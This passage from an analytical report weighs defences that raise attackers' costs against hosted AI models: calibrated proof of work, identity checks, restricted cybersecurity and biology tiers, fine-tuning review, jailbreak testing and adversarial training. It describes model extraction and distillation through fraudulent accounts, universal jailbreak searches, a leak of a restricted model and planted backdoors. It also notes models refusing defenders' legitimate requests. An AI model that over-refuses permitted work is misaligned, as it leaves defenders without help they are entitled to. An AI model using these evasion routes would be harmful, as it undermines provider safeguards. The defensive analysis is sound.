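Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated how much computing time a crawler would need to solve such puzzles. A small virtual machine that Google provides for free can compute about two million hashes per second. Ormandy assumed one website for each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The machine could solve a puzzle for each of those websites in about six minutes, which would give a crawler access to them all for a week.

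That estimate assumes that the crawler keeps its access for the full week. A crawler that solved a new puzzle for every page would do far more work, but each puzzle takes the same machine only 1/32 of a second, so the puzzles for a million pages would take less than nine hours. Zakaria (2026) similarly complained that a crawler can use one solved puzzle for so many pages that the work per page is almost zero, while a person waits for seconds. The wait is longest on old phones and other slow devices.

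The software-hosting site Codeberg found that Anubis blocked most scraping for several months, until many crawlers could solve its puzzles, according to the scraping company Scrappey. This suggests that missing software had stopped the crawlers, not the amount of computation. In an online discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, one commenter contrasted Anubis with password hashing, where the attacker does almost all of the computation. A crawler needs to load each page only once, as a reader does, so it does no more computation per page than the reader.

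### Pricing a query by what it reveals

A uniform puzzle would have the same weakness on a hosted model, so a provider would want to require more computation for suspicious queries. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) designed a way to do this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. They wanted to prevent model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Their models were image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "7" or "truck".

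They measured how much each answer reveals with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result discloses about the data behind it. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, changing one record hardly changes the result, so the result reveals little about that record. With a larger ε, it may reveal more. The researchers used this privacy loss as a stand-in for how much a query helps someone copy the model.

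To estimate it, the provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains a small model, called a teacher, on each. There were 250 teachers for the simplest images. When a query arrives, every teacher votes for a label. Each training record belongs to only one teacher, so changing a record can change at most one vote. The estimate is low when nearly all the teachers agree, because one vote makes no difference, and high when they are almost evenly split, because one vote could decide the outcome.

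To put a number on this, the method considers adding random noise of size σ to the vote counts. If label *w* wins with *n*<sub>*w*</sub> votes and each other label *i* gets *n*<sub>*i*</sub>, the estimated chance that noise changes the winner is

½ Σ<sub>*i*≠*w*</sub> erfc((*n*<sub>*w*</sub> − *n*<sub>*i*</sub>) / 2σ),

where erfc is a standard function that falls quickly towards zero as its input grows. Suppose that σ is 10, the value used with 250 teachers. If 240 teachers vote "7" and 10 vote "1", the chance is practically zero. If the vote is 130 to 120, it is ½ erfc(0.5), or about 24%. The provider converts this into a privacy cost and adds it to the user's running total. The noise exists only in this calculation, and the user gets the main model's ordinary answer.

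### From privacy cost to puzzle

The provider then compares the user's total with what an ordinary user would have after the same number of queries. If the difference is *x*, the next puzzle should take time proportional to *a*<sup>*x*</sup>. As *x* grows, this time rises slowly at first and then very fast. The researchers set *a* to 1.0075, which less than doubled ordinary users' total time.

The puzzle comes from Hashcash. The provider sends a string of characters, and the user must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with *k* zero bits. Each bit of a good hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each try has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of success. Finding a solution therefore takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> tries on average, but checking it takes only one hash. The original Hashcash program counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so one more zero made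 the puzzle 16 times harder. Dziedzic and colleagues counted single bits, so one more zero only doubles the work, which allows finer control over the difficulty.

Suppose that *a*<sup>*x*</sup> gives the time in seconds and that the user's computer makes a million tries per second.

| Difference from an ordinary user (*x*) | Target time | Zero bits (*k*) | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 second | 20 | About 1 million |
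| 100 | 2.1 seconds | 21 | About 2.1 million |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 31 | About 2.1 billion |

These numbers illustrate the calculation and don't reproduce the experiments. The attackers in the paper ended with differences well above 1,000 but took far less time than the formula would give, so the researchers presumably capped or rescaled the puzzles.

### What the experiments found

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence against eight attacks, using four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects). They reported that attackers' privacy cost grew up to seven times faster than ordinary users' and that attackers had to do up to 100 times more work. In the results for handwritten digits, the amount of extra work depended on the attack.

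| Who is querying | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| CopyCat attack | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 92.7% |
| DataFree attack | Synthetic images | 2 million | 14,375 seconds | 276,904 seconds | 95.2% |
| Jacobian attack | A few digits and altered versions of them | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 91 seconds | 81.4% |
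| MixMatch attack | Digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

CopyCat took almost 300 times as long with puzzles as without, more than the headline figure. But MixMatch, which produced the best copy, took only 14% longer, the same increase as for an ordinary user, because it sends the kind of image the model was built for and its queries look normal. The researchers pointed out that an attacker may not be able to collect such images. If the attacker can, the defence mostly slows the attacks that produce worse copies.

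The defence also requires extra computation from the provider. Labelling 64 images took about a quarter of a second without it. Calculating the privacy cost raised that to 0.46 seconds for digits and 2.2 seconds for house numbers. Simpler measures, such as the uncertainty of the model's answer, added almost no time. However, an attacker who sees the model's probabilities can calculate those measures too, whereas the privacy cost depends on training data that only the provider has.

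### Many accounts and longer answers

The provider keeps a running total for each account, so it has to know which queries come from the same person. In the illustrative table above, an attacker who reaches a difference of 1,000 on one account has to solve a 29-minute puzzle. If ten accounts share the same queries equally, each reaches 100 and gets a puzzle of about two seconds, for a total of 21 seconds.

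Dziedzic and colleagues anticipated this and replied that each account would still have to solve its own puzzles. They added that a provider could instead set the puzzle difficulty separately for each query, so that splitting queries between accounts would save no computation. They left building and testing this version to future work. It would lose some of the evidence of an attack, because a provider can infer much less from one odd query than from a thousand.

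There appears to be no published test of calibrated proof of work on a language model. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on protecting language models, lists calibrated proof of work among earlier defences. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but none was proof of work. Three tried to detect suspicious queries, six altered the answers, and one tested afterwards whether a suspect model was a copy.

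Adapting the method would be hard. Teachers can vote on ten labels, but two good essays written for the same prompt may not share a sentence, so the provider would need another way to measure agreement. It would also have to train and run many teachers good enough to be informative. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) found that the assumptions behind older defences did not transfer directly to text queries. Some of those defences rely on the whole attack coming from one account, but attackers can spread it over many accounts and mix it with ordinary requests.

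### Distillation campaigns

Some companies already copy commercial language models by training their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is also a standard way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

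The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a computation requirement that rose with each account's total would have grown little for the average account. Anthropic wrote that the companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

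The campaigns grew after Anthropic published this account. In June, it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). By September, it was attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added together. All of these figures are Anthropic's own counts.

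A puzzle that ordinary users would accept could not have made much difference to attackers of this size. If each of the 16 million exchanges had required one second of computation, at five cents per hour of processor time, the campaign would have cost about $220 more. Adding $1 million would have required 75 minutes of computation per exchange, and a rival that avoids much of the cost of developing a leading model might well pay that much.

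Providers could charge money instead. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggested raising the price of a query according to how much it reveals. But many providers already charge for each query, and the distillation campaigns happened anyway. Attackers also find ways to pay less. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Others buy records of other people's conversations with a model, so a charge on new queries doesn't affect them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this practice as harder to stop than direct querying.

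Anthropic listed its responses in February, and none of them was a computational puzzle. It built tools to detect distillation and coordinated accounts, shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities, and tightened checks on the kinds of account attackers most often abused. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The three agencies recommended much the same measures, including subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers.

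Altering answers also makes copying a model harder, because the attacker spends as much on each query but gets worse training data. The provider has to identify attackers correctly, since honest customers it wrongly suspects get worse answers too. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the defences varied in how well they worked against different attacks. Attackers could also paraphrase the answers to weaken hidden marks meant to identify a copy, though this sometimes made the copy less capable.

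### When one answer is enough

Copying a model takes thousands or millions of queries, so the computation required for each one adds up, but someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few answers. Dwork and Naor thought it would not matter much if someone found a way to cheat their system for deterring junk email, because a cheat who sent only a few messages would do little harm, and one who sent many would attract suspicion. That is reasonable for junk email, but a single answer that gets a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen could do great harm.

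A price high enough to deter the novice with $30,000 in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* would make the model useless to everyone else. If the novice needed 100 answers, using up their budget would require a puzzle costing $300 per answer. At five cents per hour of processor time, every user would need 6,000 hours, or 250 days on one processor, for each question.

Calibrated proof of work would not solve this, because the computation it requires depends on how much an answer reveals about the training data, not on how dangerous the answer is. It requires the least computation when the teacher models give the same answer. If a model had learned a dangerous fact well, the teachers would probably agree on it, so asking about it would take relatively little computation. A provider could instead require more computation for more dangerous questions, but it would first have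 to recognise them, and then it could refuse to answer.

Requiring computation for each query is more useful while an attacker is searching for a reusable jailbreak, because most attempts fail, as most password guesses do. A provider could require more computation after each suspicious attempt and leave most users unaffected, but it would need to link the attempts to one person. Borderline requests might also justify a computational puzzle, much as Back used Hashcash to keep a filter from blocking legitimate mail, but solving it would show only that the user was willing to do some computation, as a determined attacker would be.

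## Identity checks and restricted access as a cost

A provider can instead ask who the user is and why they need the model. The *access cost* of a capability is whatever someone must provide or go through before they may use it, such as a passport, an employer's backing, a professional certificate or a two-week wait for a decision. Honest specialists face the same requirements, but they usually have the documents already. An impostor has to obtain or forge them, and may have to start again after being caught.

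### How an identity differs from computation

An attacker who needs a thousand times more computation can rent it at the market price. Identities are harder to buy in bulk, even though an online identity check costs under $2 per user, according to Wybitul (2025) in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, who has just under $30,000, could pay for about 15,000 checks but would struggle to find 15,000 real people to take them. For the most sensitive capabilities, money may not be enough to get even one account. OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

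A provider can also ban a verified identity at any time, but it has no further control over a user who has solved a puzzle. An attacker needs a new identity after each ban, while an honest user keeps the same one for years. The burden of identity checks therefore depends on how people behave, whereas a uniform puzzle requires the same work from everyone.

Using a verified identity also leaves a record. The provider can connect requests that a person made weeks apart, and investigators have a name to start from if something goes wrong. Wybitul expected simple ID checks to help mainly by creating this audit trail and deterring misuse. The deterrent is weaker for attackers who don't mind being identified, such as foreign intelligence officers whom no court can reach.

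### Stolen, rented and bought accounts

Attackers can get around identity checks by stealing a qualified person's login, paying that person to run queries, or buying accounts that someone else opened under false names. The companies that distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts could buy accounts much as they could buy processor time.

Stolen logins are also common in ordinary hacking. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack in February by someone with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices. Those devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity.

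However, the distillers' accounts gave them only what ordinary customers could get. Providers can demand much more for a restricted capability, including things a thief doesn't get by stealing a password. OpenAI requires individuals in its cybersecurity programme to own a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. Organisations can use its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses. Anthropic makes members of its own programme replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

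An accomplice with access can get around identity checks and access restrictions by entering someone else's questions. But accomplices risk their reputations and perhaps their jobs, so they are likely to charge for their help. A lone novice may not know anyone who qualifies for access, while an intelligence agency might be able to place an employee at a company that does.

### Matching answers to users

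Many requests are dangerous only if the wrong person makes them. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to make a virus harder to fight. Most safeguards judge only the text of the conversation, where anyone can invent a respectable purpose. Wybitul proposed an access-control system that would also use what the provider has verified about the user:

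1. The provider and experts in each field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. They choose a check for each category. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, decides whether the answer belongs to a restricted one.
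4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category.
5. A user who has passed gets the answer. For anyone else, the system might refuse and name the missing check or, if the classifier is unsure, log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

The proposal is partly a defense against attackers who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Existing safeguards allow many of these questions because each has honest uses. Wybitul's scheme blocks borderline answers by default, so users need a credential to get them, however cleverly they word the question. Sorting answers also helps against disguised questions, because an attacker can rephrase a question but still needs the dangerous information in the answer.

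Wybitul considered three ways to do the sorting. A provider could train separate models with different knowledge. This would be robust because an unauthorised user's model would not contain the restricted material, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models. It could also confine each kind of restricted knowledge to its own module within one model and monitor when that module activates, which Wybitul described as entirely theoretical. The most practical option was a separate classifier that checks the model's answers. The classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference.

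Wybitul estimated that even if the system required a check for every question about pathogens, it would affect only 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a keyword search of the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. It is a poor guide to the burden on biologists, who would face most of the checks, or on companies that use other plans. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that some countries don't issue the certificates the system would rely on.

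### Restricted cybersecurity models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes similar to this proposal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, Fable's classifiers passed cybersecurity requests and most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Vetted users of Mythos 5 could get answers from the stronger model in their approved areas.

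OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces refusals on general models for approved users, and its upper tier adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming software flaws |
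| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional security testing, and stricter account security | Authorised test attacks, including writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an ID check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
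| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, with stronger verification | Specialised cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |

The evidence Anthropic requires for its middle tier would be hard for an impostor to assemble quickly. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as entries in public registries.

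Other parts of the process rely on the applicant's word, such as an organisation's statement that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. The lowest tier requires much less evidence, and Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days. Anyone it rejects can apply again after seven days, so a failed attempt sets an applicant back little unless the company links the new application to the old one.

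Both companies limit how customers share access. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a member offers to clients, and does not yet accept products that let outsiders write prompts for the model. If an organisation has more users than approved in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

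Anthropic keeps records of how people use Mythos models for 30 days by default, to look for misuse that may be visible only across many requests. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a newer arrangement in which large customers will store the records on their own systems. Automated monitoring will continue, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. This protects confidential data but is a weaker check if the customer itself is misusing the model.

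### Restricted biology models

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so a verified penetration tester is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

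OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must also declare that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse of its access. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application.

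The contract also requires the institution to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the institution's credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. A university therefore has a financial reason to monitor its researchers, and it can do so more closely than OpenAI can. The requirement may discourage careless institutions from applying, but also small ones that can't take on the risk.

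### What has gone wrong

The clearest failure was in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too dangerous to release. A handful of people in a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group worked out where the model was hosted by combining leaked information with the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report.

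According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. The incident still shows how an attacker can get around access restrictions by using someone else's approved access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access.

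An identity check also helps only with the facts it verifies. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

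OpenAI had a smaller failure in its verification process. It found what it called a technical issue, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

Restrictions also keep out people they are meant to serve. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. By September, Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards so that coding users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity classifiers. It did this partly by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, while still restricting the writing of code to exploit them. Easier access for honest users also means easier access for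 attackers, at least for finding flaws.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Fine-tuning can undo a hosted model's safeguards, so a provider needs to control fine-tuning as well as ordinary queries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that a customer could submit a dataset to the provider's internal team, which would fine-tune the model and test it before handing it back. This would give the provider a chance to notice if the training had added a dangerous capability.

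The paper recommends checking the customer as well. It takes this approach from banks, which must verify their clients and investigate some more closely, such as those with ties to high-risk countries. A provider would first decide which uses justify access to a sensitive model, then check over time that each customer's queries match their declared use.

Each stage catches something different. Checking customers' identities makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, and screening the data can stop an obviously harmful job before it runs. Published research finds that screening can miss harmful training. Testing the finished model can catch some of what screening missed, because it examines the model's behavior, however innocent the data seemed. The tests can cover only some of the possible requests, so the provider also needs to monitor how the customer uses the model.

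Raising the price of fine-tuning would add less protection, because a $1,000 job adds only ten cents to each of 10,000 later queries. But the provider can delete the altered model as soon as it detects misuse. If it did so after 20 queries, the job would have cost the attacker $50 per query, and to continue, the attacker would have to pay for another job and get it past the same checks.

Human review is expensive, so a provider is unlikely to apply it to every small job. It could automate screening for ordinary customers and reserve its internal team for models with dangerous capabilities.

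### How long expert testers need

Fable and similar models are open to everyone, so their safeguards have to work without an access check. Developers invite outside experts to try to break these safeguards before and after release. Many look for a universal jailbreak, which Davies defines in *State of Jailbreaks* as a way past the safeguards that works throughout a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Davies, who leads the testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that they had found a way past the safeguards of every leading model they tested.

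Computer Weekly reported that the time the AI Security Institute took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The increase applied only to some kinds of malicious request, and the strength of safeguards varied between models.

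*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported in May that a team at the AI Security Institute had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Fable 5, which Anthropic released the following month, withstood longer testing. Outside testers, whom Anthropic offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, although the institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic later said that testing before launch had totalled thousands of hours and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in that model.

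These figures are hard to compare. The six hours led to a success but the 1,000 hours did not, so we can't use the 1,000 hours to estimate how long a success would take. Twenty-five people searching full time would reach 1,000 hours in a week. The testers are experts, and a novice might take far longer or never succeed. But Anthropic already uses an automated attacker in its own tests, and outsiders can automate their searches too.

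### Making attackers search again

Attackers can reuse a jailbreak, so even making them search a long time for one protects less than imposing a cost on every use. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $100,000. That is ten times the budget of RAND's second class of attacker, but only a tenth of a cybercrime syndicate's. If the syndicate uses the jailbreak 10,000 times, the search costs it $10 per use.

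Anthropic does not expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. If the provider finds and closes the gap, the attacker has to search again. If it also bans the accounts involved, the attacker needs new ones. Let *F* be the cost of the search and *n* the number of uses before the provider closes the gap. Let *A* be the cost of an account, *m* the number of uses before a ban and *c* the ordinary price of a query. Each use then costs about

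*F*/*n* + *A*/*m* + *c*.

Suppose that *F* is $100,000 and that a verified account costs an attacker $500 to obtain. With a slow response, the jailbreak lasts for 10,000 uses and each account for 50, so each use costs $20, excluding the price of the query. With a fast response, the jailbreak lasts for 100 uses and each account for two, so each use costs $1,250, again excluding the query. The faster response makes misuse more than 60 times as expensive, before query prices, without charging honest users more.

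But closing a jailbreak quickly adds little to an attacker's costs if the jailbreak was very quick to find. If finding it takes six hours and costs $600, and it is closed after 100 uses, the search adds only $6 to the cost of each use. The cost of replacing a banned account then matters much more, but it is substantial only if verification is hard to pass. If a model is open to everyone, a banned attacker may need only a new email address and payment card.

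The attacker may not have to repeat the whole search after a gap is closed either, because a small variation on the old jailbreak might still work and experience from the first search makes the second faster. The provider also has to notice the misuse, which is harder if the attacker spreads it over many accounts or the provider can't access the records. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could help providers decide which ones to fix first.

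An attacker who needs only one dangerous answer gains nothing from using a jailbreak more than once. If they find the jailbreak themselves, they spend all of *F*, however quickly the provider responds. If someone else has already published it, they spend almost nothing until the provider blocks it, and by then they may have their answer.

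## Whether extra compute helps the defender more than the attacker

A developer can also try to make jailbreaks harder to find by using more computation to train the model against attacks, let it reason for longer before it answers, or run stronger filters around it. Attackers can use more computation too, so the outcome depends on how much more they need to keep up. The *exchange rate* is the factor by which an attacker must increase their computation to keep the same chance of success when the defender's computation doubles.

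If the computation an attack needs grows in proportion to *D*<sup>*s*</sup>, where *D* is the defender's computation, then each doubling of *D* multiplies the attacker's computation by 2<sup>*s*</sup>. This factor is the exchange rate. Plain key stretching has a rate of 2, so both sides' computation grows by the same factor. For scrypt the rate is about 4. Ten doublings multiply the defender's computation by about a thousand. They multiply the attacker's by about a million at a rate of 4, but by only 58 at a rate of 1.5.

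The exchange rate describes growth, not which side has the advantage. Plain key stretching can stop a thief even at a rate of 2, because the thief makes millions of guesses for each legitimate login. Similarly, a developer trains a model against attacks once, while attackers may have to spend compute on each attack. A rate below 2 therefore doesn't mean that attacks take little compute, but if the defender keeps adding compute in the same way, the defender's position will weaken against an attacker whose compute budget grows as fast.

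### Training models to resist attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how the compute needed for attack and defence grows together. They used two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 8 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Most of their tests used models adapted to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. In these tests, an attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly. One other task tested whether chat models refused harmful requests. The attacks were programs that search for text to add to a prompt and succeed more often the longer they run.

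Making a model larger did not reliably protect it. When Pythia models classified film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam classification, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The researchers then tested adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right answer even when an attacker has altered the input. It works in rounds:

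1. Attack the current model on 200 training examples and add the altered examples to a pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered.
3. Attack the newly trained model, which may have different weaknesses, and repeat.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it more. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of a Pythia model's original training succeeded against that model about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, or about as much as ten such attacks, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

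Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attack needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defence compute less than doubled the compute the attack needed. The increase was even smaller when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models resisted slightly altered attacks better, but no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more.

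A developer can also switch to a larger model, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The researchers argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it.

That is an extrapolation from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Attacking a larger model also takes more compute partly because each query does, and that increase applies to honest users too. Howe and colleagues add that larger models are more capable and so more attractive to attack, which weakens the condition that the attacker's reward is bounded. They tested only one kind of defence, mostly on classifiers, and noted that more efficient forms of adversarial training might improve the defender's rate. Their strongest attack needed access to the weights, which someone attacking a hosted model doesn't have.

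### How the cost of defence grows with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the same data to test part of this argument. Canale modelled the defence computation needed to keep attack success below a fixed target as *B*(*N*) = *a* × *N*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the model's number of parameters. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much defence computation. If α is below 1, defence takes a shrinking share of any budget that grows in proportion to *N*. Canale preregistered the method and decision rule before examining the outcomes.

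For the spam task, the defence computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed only about four times as much. Defence computation fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, to 0.03% for the largest, with 2.6 billion.

Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. These measured how much training it takes to correct other faults, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever view the user states. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several estimates at once.

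| What the training corrects | Models | Exponent | Interval | Does the cost grow more slowly than model size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam detection | Pythia | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Yes |
| Attacks on film-review sorting | Pythia | 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Yes |
| Attacks on password matching | Pythia | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Yes |
| Attacks on comparing word lengths | Pythia | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |
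| False answers | Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Yes |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| A planted backdoor with a known trigger | Qwen2.5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. More training usually did not make up for not knowing the trigger. A defender who knew it could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples at all five model sizes, but when the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of them.

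Canale measured defence computation against model size *N* rather than against attack computation, but a rough exchange rate can be derived for the spam task. The test attack ran for a fixed number of steps, and each step uses computation in proportion to *N*. Attack computation therefore grew as *N*, while defence computation grew as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>. As *N* increases, each doubling of defence computation corresponds to an increase in attack computation by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.60</sup>, or about 3.2. The ends of the exponent's 95% interval give factors of 2.4 and 5.2.

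This supports the argument that larger models could favour the defender, but it leaves out the larger model's original training, which took hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as defending it. Pythia's original training compute also grew in proportion to *N*, and including it brings the exchange rate back to about 2. A developer therefore gets the better rate only if they want a larger model for reasons other than robustness.

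The true exponent for the spam task may be higher than 0.60. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, which probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale proved that if a cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, measurements on small models underestimate how fast it grows on large ones. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the cost of correcting false answers and risky dispositions did grow faster among the larger models, and roughly in proportion to size among the largest.

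The exponent also depends on the defence. Pythia models trained against a weaker attack than the one in the test did not reach the 10% target at any size.

### Spending more computation on each answer

Adversarial training requires the developer to anticipate what attacks will look like. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a more general defence, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks.

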